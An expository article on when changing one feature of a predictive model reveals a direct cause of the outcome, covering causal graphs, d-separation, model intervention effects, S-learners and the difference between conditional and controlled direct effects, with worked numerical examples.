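# When changing a feature in a predictive model reveals a direct cause, and what unobserved features do to that reading

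## Prediction, intervention and causal graphs

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate something not yet known, called the outcome. For example, it might use a patient's age, diet and blood pressure to estimate whether the patient will have a heart attack. In supervised learning, an algorithm builds the model from past cases with known outcomes. The model is often a black box, meaning that its formula is too long or complicated for anyone to see why it gave a particular prediction.

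One common way to explain such a model is to set one feature to a baseline value, leave the others as they are and record how far the prediction moves. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call this change a model intervention effect and ask when it reveals a direct cause of the real outcome. The intervention changes the model's input but nothing about the patient. Whether the patient's actual risk would move in the same way if the feature itself were changed depends on the process that produced the data, which is usually described with a causal graph.

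### Predicting and intervening

A supervised model estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of the outcome Y among cases whose features X happen to have the values x. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, this probability does not in general show how the outcome would respond if someone changed a feature. They imagine a dataset on people's diets, lifestyles and heart attacks in their sixties. A model fitted to it can estimate a person's risk. If she wants to know which habit to give up, she needs P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of the outcome if X were set to x.

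The expression do(X = x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, whatever value X would otherwise have taken. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, contrast this with conditioning, as in P(Y | X = x), which looks only at the cases where X already has the value x. Intervening changes the system itself, and other variables may change in response.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey article, makes the operator exact with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y:

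x = u_X
y = βx + u_Y

Here u_X and u_Y stand for the background factors that affect the disease and the symptom, and β is how many units the symptom worsens per unit of disease. Pearl reads each equation in one direction only, with the terms on the right determining the variable on the left. The second line therefore can't be rearranged into x = (y − u_Y)/β and read as saying that the symptom produces the disease, even though the algebra is valid. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Setting the disease to x₀ gives an average symptom of βx₀, if the background factors average zero. Setting the symptom to some value, say with a painkiller, doesn't change the disease, because the equation x = u_X still holds. A doctor who merely observes a severe symptom should still raise her estimate of the disease, so P(disease | symptom) differs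 from P(disease | do(symptom)).

More data of the same kind will not solve this problem. Even a complete record of how often each symptom accompanies each disease does not show what would happen if someone treated the symptom. Pearl writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", and that observational data cannot test that assumption.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph records such assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the method to the biologist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 combined equations with arrow diagrams of cause and effect. The modern form is the directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each variable is a node, each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

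If an arrow in a graph runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. If a chain of arrows of any length leads from A to B, A is an ancestor of B and B is a descendant of A. A path is any sequence of connected nodes, whichever way the arrows between them point. In a causal graph, a parent is a direct cause of its child. It appears in the equation that sets the child's value, so changing it can change the child even when every other variable in the graph stays fixed.

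Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables are included. Hot weather leads to drownings mostly because it brings people into the water. In a graph with a node for the number of swimmers, temperature is an ancestor of drownings and the number of swimmers is a parent. If the graph omits the number of swimmers, temperature becomes the direct cause.

The assumptions in a causal graph lie mostly in its missing arrows. As Pearl notes, an arrow from A to B only allows for an influence of unknown strength, possibly none. Omitting the arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means that A has exactly zero direct influence on B.

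Three roles matter for everything that follows.

- A confounder is a common cause of two variables, as temperature is for ice cream sales and drownings.
- A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, as the swimmers do between temperature and drownings.
- A collider is a node on a path where two arrows meet head to head, as in A → C ← B.

A variable is a confounder or a mediator only relative to a particular pair of variables or a particular path. Li and colleagues give the case of two features, X and T, where X affects T and both affect the outcome. X is a confounder when the effect of T is being studied, and T is a mediator of the effect of X. A method that examines each feature of a model in turn encounters both situations in the same dataset.

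Suppose an unrecorded confounder affects both the disease and the symptom, so that their background factors u_X and u_Y are correlated. Pearl shows that, with disease and symptom scaled to mean zero and variance one, their covariance is β + Cov(u_X, u_Y), while the effect of an intervention on the disease is still β. If β is 0 and the background covariance is 0.3, the association is 0.3 even though the disease has no effect on the symptom. If β is 0.3, the association is 0 when the background covariance is −0.3, and it has the wrong sign, at −0.2, when the background covariance is −0.5.

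### Which paths carry association

A graph also determines which variables can be statistically associated, through a rule called d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). Pearl and colleagues compare paths to pipes and association to water. Two variables are associated if at least one pipe between them is open, and a single blockage anywhere along a pipe closes it.

What blocks a path depends on the variables that the analyst conditions on, a set usually written Z. There are two rules:

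1. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, association flows through B unless B is in Z. Knowing the temperature, for instance, makes ice cream sales useless for predicting drownings.
2. At a collider A → B ← C, association does not flow unless B, or some descendant of B, is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are d-separated given Z and will not be associated among cases with the same values of Z.

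A coin example illustrates the collider rule, which surprises most people. Two people each toss a fair coin independently, and a bell rings if either coin shows heads. When the bell has rung, the first coin must be heads if the second is tails, but it is heads only half the time if the second is heads. Conditioning on the bell, the collider, therefore makes the independent tosses dependent. Pearl and colleagues add an unreliable witness who reports whether the bell rang. Conditioning on this report, a descendant of the collider, also opens the path between the tosses, though the resulting association is weaker.

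The rules combine on longer paths. If the only path between Z₁ and Y is Z₁ → W ← X → Y, the two are independent when we condition on nothing, because the collider W blocks the path. Conditioning on W opens the path, and conditioning on X as well blocks it again, because X is the middle of a fork.

An analyst studying one cause can choose which variables to condition on, but a predictive model conditions on all of its inputs at once. When someone varies a single feature, the set Z therefore consists of every other feature, including any confounders, mediators and colliders.

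### From the graph to the data and back

Two assumptions connect a causal graph to a dataset. According to the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. The joint probability of all the variables then splits into one factor per variable. If temperature affects both sales and drownings and there are no other arrows,

P(temperature, sales, drownings) = P(temperature) × P(sales | temperature) × P(drownings | temperature).

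Pearl proves that the condition holds for any acyclic graph whose background factors are independent of one another. When it holds, variables that are d-separated in the graph are also independent in the data.

Inferring causes from data requires the converse principle, faithfulness. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) states it as the condition that the data contain no independences beyond those that the Markov condition implies. A lack of association is then evidence of a missing connection, whereas without faithfulness a real cause might produce no association.

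Faithfulness can fail when two causal paths cancel. Suppose each degree of cold outdoors cools a house by half a degree, but also makes the thermostat run the heating enough to warm it by half a degree. Outdoor temperature is a direct cause of indoor temperature, yet the records would show no association between them. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) notes that a violation needs exact cancellation, which has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are drawn at random from a continuous range. The paper adds that faithfulness fails more easily than the Markov condition does. One reason may be that some systems, like the thermostat, are designed to cancel effects. Near-cancellation is also a problem, because a very small association is hard to distinguish from none in a dataset of ordinary size. Pearl counts faithfulness among the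 causal assumptions, so it too has to come from outside the data.

### Ice cream and drowning

Cheng and colleagues use ice cream sales and drownings to show how a prediction can respond to a feature that has no effect. Some invented figures make the mechanism visible. Hot and cold weeks are equally common. Sales are high in 80% of hot weeks and 20% of cold ones. The probability that someone drowns in a given week is 0.3 if the week is hot and 0.1 if it is cold, whatever the sales. In 1,000 weeks one would expect:

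| Weather | Sales | Weeks | Weeks with a drowning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | High | 400 | 120 | 0.3 |
| Hot | Low | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Cold | High | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Cold | Low | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

The first model's only input is sales. Of the 500 weeks with high sales, 130 include a drowning, so the model predicts 0.26. Of the 500 weeks with low sales, 70 do, so it predicts 0.14. Switching the input from low to high therefore raises the prediction by 0.12. This is correct as a forecast, because high sales are a sign of hot weather, and 80% of high-sales weeks are hot.

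When the model also takes temperature as an input, the difference disappears. It predicts 0.3 in hot weeks and 0.1 in cold weeks, at either level of sales. The prediction therefore changes by 0.2 when only temperature changes, and not at all when only sales change.

An actual intervention agrees with the second model. If the authorities closed every ice cream shop, half the weeks would still be hot, and the probability of a drowning would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if they somehow kept sales high all year. The calculation is an instance of what Pearl and colleagues call the adjustment formula:

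P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The formula averages the probability of the outcome within each group z, weighting each group by its share of the population. It is valid when Z consists of exactly the parents of X. Here temperature is the only parent of sales.

A missing feature can also make a beneficial drug look harmful. Pearl and colleagues describe 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. Women recovered less often and took the drug far more often, so in the pooled data about 78% of those who took it recovered, against 83% of those who did not. A model without gender as an input would therefore predict a lower chance of recovery for a patient on the drug. Adjusting for gender with the adjustment formula gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and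 78.2% without it, a gain of five percentage points.

Adding an input can hide part of a treatment's effect. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, the extra variable is blood pressure, measured after treatment. The drug works partly by changing blood pressure, so comparing only patients with equal blood pressure leaves out that part of its effect. This case can't be distinguished from the one with gender by the table of numbers, only by the direction of an arrow in the causal graph.

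The ice cream figures fit two graphs equally well: the sensible one, in which temperature affects both sales and drownings, and sales → temperature → drownings, in which ice cream warms the weather. The only independence either graph implies is between sales and drownings given temperature, so no statistical test on these three variables could favour one graph over the other. If the second graph were true, raising sales would raise the probability of a drowning by 0.12. This is the total effect, the change in the outcome when everything that sales influence can change too. Sales are not a direct cause of drownings in either graph, so the difference of 0 from the model with two inputs is correct for the direct effect.

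It is correct because temperature was among the inputs and the model's probabilities were exact. With a real dataset, an analyst can rarely be sure of either. What must be true of the features, the data and the model for a difference in predictions to indicate a cause?

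## What changing a feature to its baseline measures

An answer needs an exact definition of the difference. Cheng and colleagues define it for features with two values, 0 for absent (the baseline) and 1 for present. Call the feature under study Xᵢ, and write x′ for the values of all the other features in one case. The model intervention effect (MIE) is

MIE(Xᵢ, Y | x′) = P(y | Xᵢ = 1, x′) − P(y | Xᵢ = 0, x′)

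where y stands for Y = 1, meaning that the outcome occurs. Both probabilities come from the model. The analyst runs the case through it twice, once with each value of the feature, and subtracts. The average model intervention effect (AMIE) is the mean of the MIEs over all the cases in a dataset, which has to come from the same population as the training data. If the outcome is a quantity such as a cost, its expected value takes the place of the probability.

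### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from smoking and high blood pressure. It gives a risk of 0.05 to people with neither, 0.10 to those with high blood pressure only, 0.15 to those who only smoke and 0.30 to those with both. Five invented patients make up the dataset:

| Patient | Smoker | High blood pressure | Predicted risk | MIE of smoking | MIE of high blood pressure |
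|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | No | No | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Mean (AMIE) | | | | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Patient 2 has a predicted risk of 0.10, which rises to 0.30 if the analyst enters her as a smoker, so her MIE of smoking is 0.20. For patients with normal blood pressure, the same change raises the predicted risk by only 0.10. If all five patients had high blood pressure, the AMIE of smoking would be 0.20 with the same model, so the AMIE depends on both the model and the dataset.

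Cheng and colleagues also describe the comparison informally as a change from a feature's current value to the baseline. Calculated that way, the average for smoking would fall from 0.14 to 0.06, because the three non-smokers are already at the baseline and would contribute zero. The formula instead compares 1 with 0 for everyone.

The method takes little computation, since each feature needs only two predictions per case. Shapley values, a popular alternative from game theory, average a feature's contribution over every subset of the other features. With 20 features, that means 524,288 subsets for each feature in each case, although faster approximations exist.

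Averaging can hide a feature's effects, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) illustrate this in *Null importance* with an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. In a perfect model of this outcome, the first coin has an MIE of 1 when the second shows tails and −1 when it shows heads. The AMIE is 0, yet every prediction depends on both coins. They also point out that several other widely used measures can hide effects in the same way. An analyst who looks at the individual MIEs as well as their mean will notice the cancellation.

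### Choosing the baseline

For a yes/no feature, the choice of baseline affects only the sign of the AMIE. If the column recorded "non-smoker" instead of "smoker", the AMIE would be −0.14. For a feature measured on a scale, the choice also affects the size. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.002 for each unit of systolic blood pressure, and a patient's reading is 150. Her blood pressure adds 0.04 to her predicted risk compared with a population mean of 130, and 0.07 compared with a healthy reading of 115. Compared with zero, which no living patient has, it adds 0.30.

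*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, lists the usual baselines: all zeros, the population mean, a case drawn from the training data, or a reference suited to the type of data, such as a blurred image. It illustrates the consequences of this choice with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the case (1, 1), where the prediction is 1.

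If the baseline is (0, 0), setting either feature alone to zero lowers the prediction by 1. These two effects add up to 2, but setting both features to zero together lowers the prediction by only 1. Integrated gradients, a method that moves all the features gradually from the baseline to their actual values and divides the total change in the prediction among them, gives each feature ½. If the baseline is (1, 0), the first feature is already at its baseline value, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1. Sarpong and Commey consider both answers valid, each for its own comparison.

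Sometimes "absent" has no sensible meaning for a single column. The insurance data that Cheng and colleagues use in one experiment record car damage in separate yes/no columns, including none, mild, moderate and severe. For a badly damaged car, applying the definition of the MIE literally sets "none" to 1 and leaves "severe" at 1, and the model still returns a number for this contradictory input.

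### Methods that use the comparison

Cheng and colleagues place several well-known methods in this family. The methods differ in what they alter:

- Prediction difference analysis, by Zintgraf and colleagues (2017), excludes one feature of an image and records how the classifier's prediction changes.
- Representation erasure, by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), erases part of the numerical representation from which a network processes language.
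- Causal Concept Effect, by Goyal and colleagues (2019), compares an image classifier's predictions with and without a whole visual concept.
- CausaLM, by Feder and colleagues (2021), extends the concept comparison to text classifiers.
- CEBaB, by Abraham and colleagues (2022), also deals with text and estimates how real-world concepts affect a language model's behaviour.

A concept such as a smile is harder to change than a column in a table, because it is spread over thousands of pixels and someone has to decide what else in the face should change with it. According to Cheng and colleagues, the three concept methods assume a simple causal graph in which every other feature is a confounder of the one under study and no direct cause of the outcome is missing.

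Some recent methods use a causal graph. Sani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, learn a graph from data, allowing for unmeasured confounding among the features, and use it to separate features that influence a model's predictions from those merely associated with the predictions. Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, draw on twin studies of heritability and use a causal graph where inputs depend on one another. They argue that most existing explanation tools are associational and generally inadequate.

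### Effects on predictions and effects on outcomes

In the worked example, switching the smoking entry from no to yes raises the predicted risk by 0.14 on average. Anyone with access to the model can confirm this by running ten predictions. The switch accounts for the whole difference, because the prediction depends only on the inputs and the analyst changed only one of them. The ten predictions do not establish the separate claim that smoking itself raises the risk of a heart attack.

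*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares how causal inference and explainable AI handle such "what if" questions. Researchers in causal inference study outcomes in the world and have to make assumptions about how the data arose, such as that there are no unrecorded confounders. In explainable AI, analysts change the inputs to a fixed model and need to assume little more than that the model is available and gives the same answer each time.

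Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who learns that the model's prediction would have changed from "rejected" to "invited" if her résumé had mentioned Python and AI. This may be true of the model, but it doesn't show that learning Python would make her a better employee, or even get her more interviews elsewhere. They warn that explanations of this kind can recommend changes that have no effect in reality.

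Researchers disagree about how much an input change can show. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the intervention as a change to the model's inputs. On this view, the inputs are the causes and the prediction is the effect, so an analyst can make causal claims about the model without claiming anything about patients.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, use causal language in this sense. They perturb a text, record how the model's output changes and infer which input and output words are causally related "under the black-box model". They tested the method on a dictionary that converts spelling into pronunciation, treating it as the black box, and largely recovered the dictionary, which is good evidence that such a method can describe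 a model correctly.

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, apply the statistics of observational studies to the same task. They treat each input in turn as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome, then reweight the cases so that the treatment is unrelated to the other inputs. The procedure assumes no unobserved confounders. This assumption is harmless when the outcome is a deterministic model's output, because only the inputs can affect that output. It is harder to justify for the real outcome, and the method's success on predictions is no reason to accept it there.

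Cheng and colleagues accept that an MIE is by itself only an association, but they want to use it to learn about the world. The conditions they set for doing this don't include knowing the full causal graph.

Others doubt that attributions can be read causally without a causal model. Sarpong and Commey write that most attributions are associations relative to a chosen reference, and are causal only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues for models that represent causal mechanisms explicitly, because the correlations behind an accurate prediction may change unpredictably when someone intervenes.

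*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) extends Pearl's point about observational data to neural networks. A network of any size cannot, in general, recover the effect of an intervention from such data alone.

This argument shows that a causal reading requires assumptions, so it does not refute Cheng and colleagues, who make several. The disagreement is about how much an analyst has to assume, which depends on the effect she wants to know. The two graphs that fitted the ice cream figures implied different total effects of sales but the same direct effect, so an analyst interested in the direct effect would not have had to choose between them. Requiring a full causal model also creates a practical problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls for such models but concedes that guarantees about counterfactuals are exceptionally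 hard to obtain in practice.

### Two classifiers with the same predictions

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) has the strongest result on the sceptical side. It calls a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that match on all the observational data also yield the same answer.

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges from a photograph whether a face is attractive. Suppose one classifier responds to whether the person is smiling, and another responds to a background factor that always has the same value as the smile. The two agree on every photograph, so no measure of accuracy can distinguish them. Suppose also that both rate a smiling man as attractive, and we ask what the rating would have been if he had not smiled. The first classifier's rating would change, but the second's would not,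 because removing the smile leaves the background factor as it was. Hwang and colleagues prove that models working directly from pixels are never causally interpretable for such questions.

Replacing the pixels with labelled features such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones" does not solve the problem in general. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling ones have high cheekbones, because smiling affects the cheeks. A photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones doesn't show whether he would still have them with a straight face. Given these percentages, anywhere from none to half of such people could keep their high cheekbones when they stop smiling. If the classifier takes cheekbones as an input, its rating of the unsmiling man is uncertain too. Their remedy is to restrict which features the model uses. A model that used only the smile and features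 that smiling does not affect would give a definite answer, though leaving features out can make it less accurate.

An MIE avoids the uncertainty by holding the cheekbones fixed. If the smile is an input to the model, the model has exactly one MIE for it in each case. But that MIE is computed for an unsmiling face with the cheekbones of a smiling one, and the man might not have looked like that if he weren't smiling.

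### What it means for a feature to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues offer a way to keep these questions apart. For each sense in which a feature might matter, they define what it would mean for the feature not to matter at all, and they call this null importance. They write X₋ⱼ for all the features other than Xⱼ. These definitions bear most directly on the MIE:

- A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it, so that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for some function g.
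- It is conditionally irrelevant if it carries no further information about the outcome once the other features are known, so that Y is independent of Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ.
- It is causally irrelevant if P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every value x.

The MIE belongs with the functional definition because the analyst computes it from the model alone. A yes/no feature is functionally irrelevant exactly when its MIE is zero for every combination of the other features.

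Raskutti and colleagues prove that functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the outcome is a noiseless function of the features and three further conditions hold. The function must be sufficiently smooth, each feature must still range over a continuum of values when the others are fixed, and no feature may be fully determined by the others. Real outcomes are usually noisy. For a yes/no outcome, the two kinds of irrelevance still coincide despite noise if the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly, as Cheng and colleagues assume, and if both values of the feature occur with every combination of the others. This is because the probability of "yes" given the features determines the outcome's entire distribution given those features.

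The link to causal irrelevance requires randomisation. A feature is causally irrelevant exactly when it has no association with the outcome, provided that chance alone decides each case's value of the feature, every value has some probability of occurring, and the recorded outcome is the one that the case's value produces. A clinical trial can meet these conditions for a drug. Datasets collected for prediction seldom contain randomised features, and some features, such as age, are never randomised.

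Even when features are randomised, a feature can have a nonzero MIE and still be causally irrelevant by this definition, because the definition uses an association that ignores the other features. Both coins are randomised, and setting one of them to heads leaves the probability of the outcome at ½. That coin is therefore causally irrelevant, although its MIE is 1 or −1 in every case.

In one of Raskutti and colleagues' counterexamples, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and Y = ½X₁ + ½X₂. The model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ predicts Y perfectly, and so does f = x₂, because the two inputs are always equal. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 moves the first model's prediction from 0 to 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. X₁ is conditionally irrelevant, because X₂ supplies all its information, but it is functionally relevant in the first model. More data could not show which model is right, because no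 case will ever have x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.

In one of their simulations, six features are noisy readings of six hidden variables, and only the hidden variables affect the outcome. The prediction function adds up the readings and multiplies the sum by 3, so raising any one reading by a unit raises the prediction by 3. The readings are functionally and conditionally relevant, since they are the only available evidence about the hidden variables. But changing a reading would not change the outcome, just as holding a match to a thermometer does not warm the room, so the readings are causally irrelevant despite their effect on the prediction.

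The opposite error occurs in a simulation with chains of three features. Each feature passes its value on to the next with some noise, and only the last affects the outcome directly. A prediction function given all three uses only the last, so changing the first while holding the others fixed doesn't change the prediction. But intervening to change the first feature in the simulated system would change the other two, and therefore the outcome.

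## Which causal effect the difference corresponds to

In the simulated chains, changing the first feature changes the outcome, but the prediction stays the same because the analyst holds the later features fixed. The size of an effect, and whether it exists at all, depends on what else is allowed to respond to the change.

Suppose exercise lowers blood pressure directly and also by reducing weight, as in this invented system:

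weight = 80 − 6 × exercise
blood pressure = 120 − 2 × exercise + 0.5 × weight

Exercise is in hours a day and weight in kilograms. Each equation also has an independent background term that averages zero, so people who exercise equally still differ in weight. A woman who weighs 80 kg and never exercises has an expected blood pressure of 160. If she starts exercising for an hour a day, her weight falls to 74 kg and her expected blood pressure to 120 − 2 + 37 = 155, a drop of 5. If she also eats more, so that she stays at 80 kg, it falls only to 158, a drop of 2.

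With enough data, a model trained on exercise and weight would learn the second equation. Raising exercise by an hour while keeping weight fixed then lowers its prediction by 2. This change is the direct effect of exercise, but it doesn't correctly predict what will happen to most people who take up exercise.

### Total, conditional and controlled effects

For a yes/no feature X and a yes/no outcome, three definitions cover most of what an analyst might want to know:

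- Total effect: P(y | do(X = 1)) − P(y | do(X = 0))
- Conditional average treatment effect (CATE): P(y | do(X = 1), W = w) − P(y | do(X = 0), W = w)
- Controlled direct effect (CDE): P(y | do(X = 1), do(Z = z)) − P(y | do(X = 0), do(Z = z))

For a measured quantity such as blood pressure, expected values again replace the probabilities.

The total effect is the average effect of changing X on the outcome over the whole population, with everything that X influences free to change. The CATE is the same average within a group of people who have the same values w of the characteristics W. Li and colleagues note that W should not normally include anything that X or the outcome affects, since these could change with X.

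The CDE involves intervening to set both X and Z. Originally, Z contained only the mediators between X and the outcome. Li and colleagues expand Z to include every other variable in the system, which brings the definition close to the model intervention effect (MIE), where every other input stays fixed. The remaining difference is that the CDE involves intervening in the world rather than changing a model's inputs.

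### The same subtraction in causal inference

Researchers who estimate CATEs already use the MIE formula under another name. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, define the CATE as the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with the same characteristics, where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is their outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so the difference has to be estimated with a model.

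Their simplest method is the S-learner, where S stands for "single". The analyst trains one model μ̂ to predict the outcome from the treatment and the other characteristics, called covariates. She then subtracts two of its predictions for each case:

estimated CATE(w) = μ̂(1, w) − μ̂(0, w)

This equals the MIE when the feature under study is the treatment and all the other features are covariates. The average of the MIE over the dataset is the average model intervention effect (AMIE).

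The method predates its name, and *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces it to marketing research on which customers an advertisement will sway and to epidemiology, where it is called "g-computation". The underlying model can be an ordinary one. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), which draws on two large trials, includes S-learners built from logistic regression and from XGBoost, a standard method for tabular prediction.

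The subtraction is causal if the data meet certain conditions. Künzel and colleagues assume no hidden confounders, which means that among people with the same covariates, treatment is unrelated to the remaining influences on the outcome. They also assume overlap, so that people with any given covariates have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) adds consistency, meaning that the recorded outcome is the one belonging to the treatment received, and no interference between cases.

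The S-learner handles the treatment like any other feature, so some algorithms may ignore it, which pushes the estimated effect towards zero. The T-learner avoids this by training separate models for treated and untreated cases.

Künzel and colleagues apply these methods to an experiment on voter turnout in Michigan's August 2006 primary election. Before the election, 38,218 registered voters received a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records and promising an updated list afterwards. Another 191,243 received nothing. The letter raised turnout by about 8.1 percentage points on average. The S-learner and the T-learner gave nearly the same individual effect estimates, with a correlation of 0.99, when both used random forests with gender, age and turnout in five earlier elections as covariates.

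The S-learner's difference can be read as the letter's causal effect because the letter was randomly assigned to households, and because a letter sent in 2006 cannot alter votes cast in 2004. The same model also gives an MIE for having voted in the 2002 primary, which was not randomised. People who follow politics are more likely to vote in both 2002 and 2006, and the other covariates may not fully capture their interest. If voting is habit-forming, part of the effect of the 2002 vote also passes through the 2004 vote, which the comparison holds fixed.

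### A different kind of effect for each feature

With an S-learner, the analyst designates one treatment and chooses covariates to suit it. An explanation of a predictive model takes each feature as the treatment in turn, and the covariates are whatever other inputs the model has. The role of these other features therefore changes from one row of the explanation to the next.

In the blood pressure system, exercise confounds the effect of weight because it lowers both weight and blood pressure. Suppose exercise varies between people with a standard deviation of one hour, and the other influences on weight have a standard deviation of 8 kg. The prediction of a linear model with weight as its only input would rise by 0.62 per kilogram, because heavier people also tend to exercise less. With exercise as a second input, the increase would be 0.5 per kilogram, which is the CATE of weight among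 people who exercise equally. This is also the total effect of an extra kilogram, because weight affects blood pressure only directly.

For exercise, weight is a mediator, and the model's −2 leaves out the path through it.

| Change | Role of the other input | Change in prediction | Total effect on blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more hour of exercise | Weight is a mediator | −2 | −5 |
| One more kilogram | Exercise is a confounder | 0.5 | 0.5 |

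Reading both rows in the same way is a mistake that epidemiologists call the "Table 2 fallacy". Westreich and Greenland named it in 2013 after the table, often the second in a paper, that lists a regression's coefficients for every variable. Li and colleagues likewise point out that the coefficients of a linear regression may be different types of causal effect, and that some may be biased estimates of any effect. A list of AMIEs for all the features of a black-box model can be misread in the same way.

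The confusion matters most when someone uses the list to choose an action. Suppose eating less salt lowers blood pressure by 3 and affects nothing else. A ranking by MIE would put salt ahead of exercise, even though taking up an hour of exercise would lower blood pressure by 5.

Li and colleagues illustrate such advice with German credit records, assuming that their causal conditions hold. Their random forest gives one applicant a 95% probability of bad credit. It estimates that having more than 100 marks in savings would raise her probability of good credit by 0.93, and that owning a house would raise it by 0.88. The second estimate is calculated with every other input unchanged, including her small savings and her lack of other loans, so it gives little information about the effect of buying a house with a mortgage, which is probably the only way she could buy one.

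An analyst who wants the total effect of exercise could leave weight out of the model. Blood pressure would then be 160 − 5 × exercise on average, and the model's difference would be −5. But leaving out a mediator can also mislead. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospitals had a policy of sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. The prediction was reasonable under that policy, but ending the policy because of it would have been dangerous.

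One reason to prefer direct effects in an explanation is that total effects can count the same path twice. When the woman takes up exercise and loses 6 kg, her blood pressure falls by 5. The total effects add up to −5 + 0.5 × (−6) = −8, because both include the path through weight, while the direct effects add up to −2 − 3 = −5. Cheng and colleagues, who describe AMIEs as average controlled direct effects, argue that an explanation including indirect causes needs the complete causal graph to avoid this double counting. That is right for dividing a change among several features, but anyone choosing a single action still needs the total effect.

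### Why the order of the features can stay unknown

An analyst has to know which features are confounders and which are mediators to tell whether a model's difference is a CATE or a CDE, but in most applications nobody has a reliable graph of the features. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, therefore rejected total effects and CATEs as explanations and chose an effect that holds all other variables at set values. Li and colleagues (2023) show that, under one main assumption, the CATE and the CDE are numerically equal.

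The proof assumes that the features include every direct cause of the outcome, though other variables may be missing. It also relies on a rule from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for turning expressions with do() into ordinary probabilities. This rule lets an analyst replace do(x) with x if deleting certain arrows from the graph leaves X and Y d-separated, given the other variables in the expression. The deleted arrows are those out of X and those into any other variable that still has a do().

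Suppose exercise E and weight W are the only direct causes of blood pressure Y. Exercise may affect weight, or weight may affect exercise because heavier people find it harder and do less of it. We cannot tell which from the data, because neither causal graph implies any independence among the three variables.

Suppose first that weight affects exercise. Then weight is a confounder, and the analyst wants a CATE, which she calculates from P(y | do(e), w).

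1. She deletes the arrow from E to Y.
2. The only path left between them is E ← W → Y, and conditioning on W blocks it.
3. The rule applies, so P(y | do(e), w) = P(y | e, w).

Now suppose that exercise affects weight. Weight is a mediator, and she wants a CDE, which she calculates from P(y | do(e), do(w)).

1. Starting with do(w), she deletes the arrow from W to Y. The path left is W ← E → Y, and E blocks it. The expression becomes P(y | do(e), w).
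2. Turning to do(e), she deletes both arrows out of E, which leaves exercise unconnected to blood pressure. The expression becomes P(y | e, w).

Both graphs lead to P(y | e, w), which an accurate predictive model estimates. The analyst can calculate the effect of exercise at a given weight without knowing which way the arrow points.

Li and colleagues extend this to any number of direct causes x₁, …, xₚ:

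P(y | do(x₁), …, do(xₖ), xₖ₊₁, …, xₚ) = P(y | x₁, …, xₚ)

The proof removes one do() at a time. After deleting the arrows out of a direct cause, any remaining path from it to the outcome arrives through either another direct cause, which blocks the path, or something the outcome affects. In the second case, an unconditioned collider blocks the path. Informally, the outcome depends only on the values of its direct causes and on independent background factors, so it makes no difference whether those values arose naturally or someone set them.

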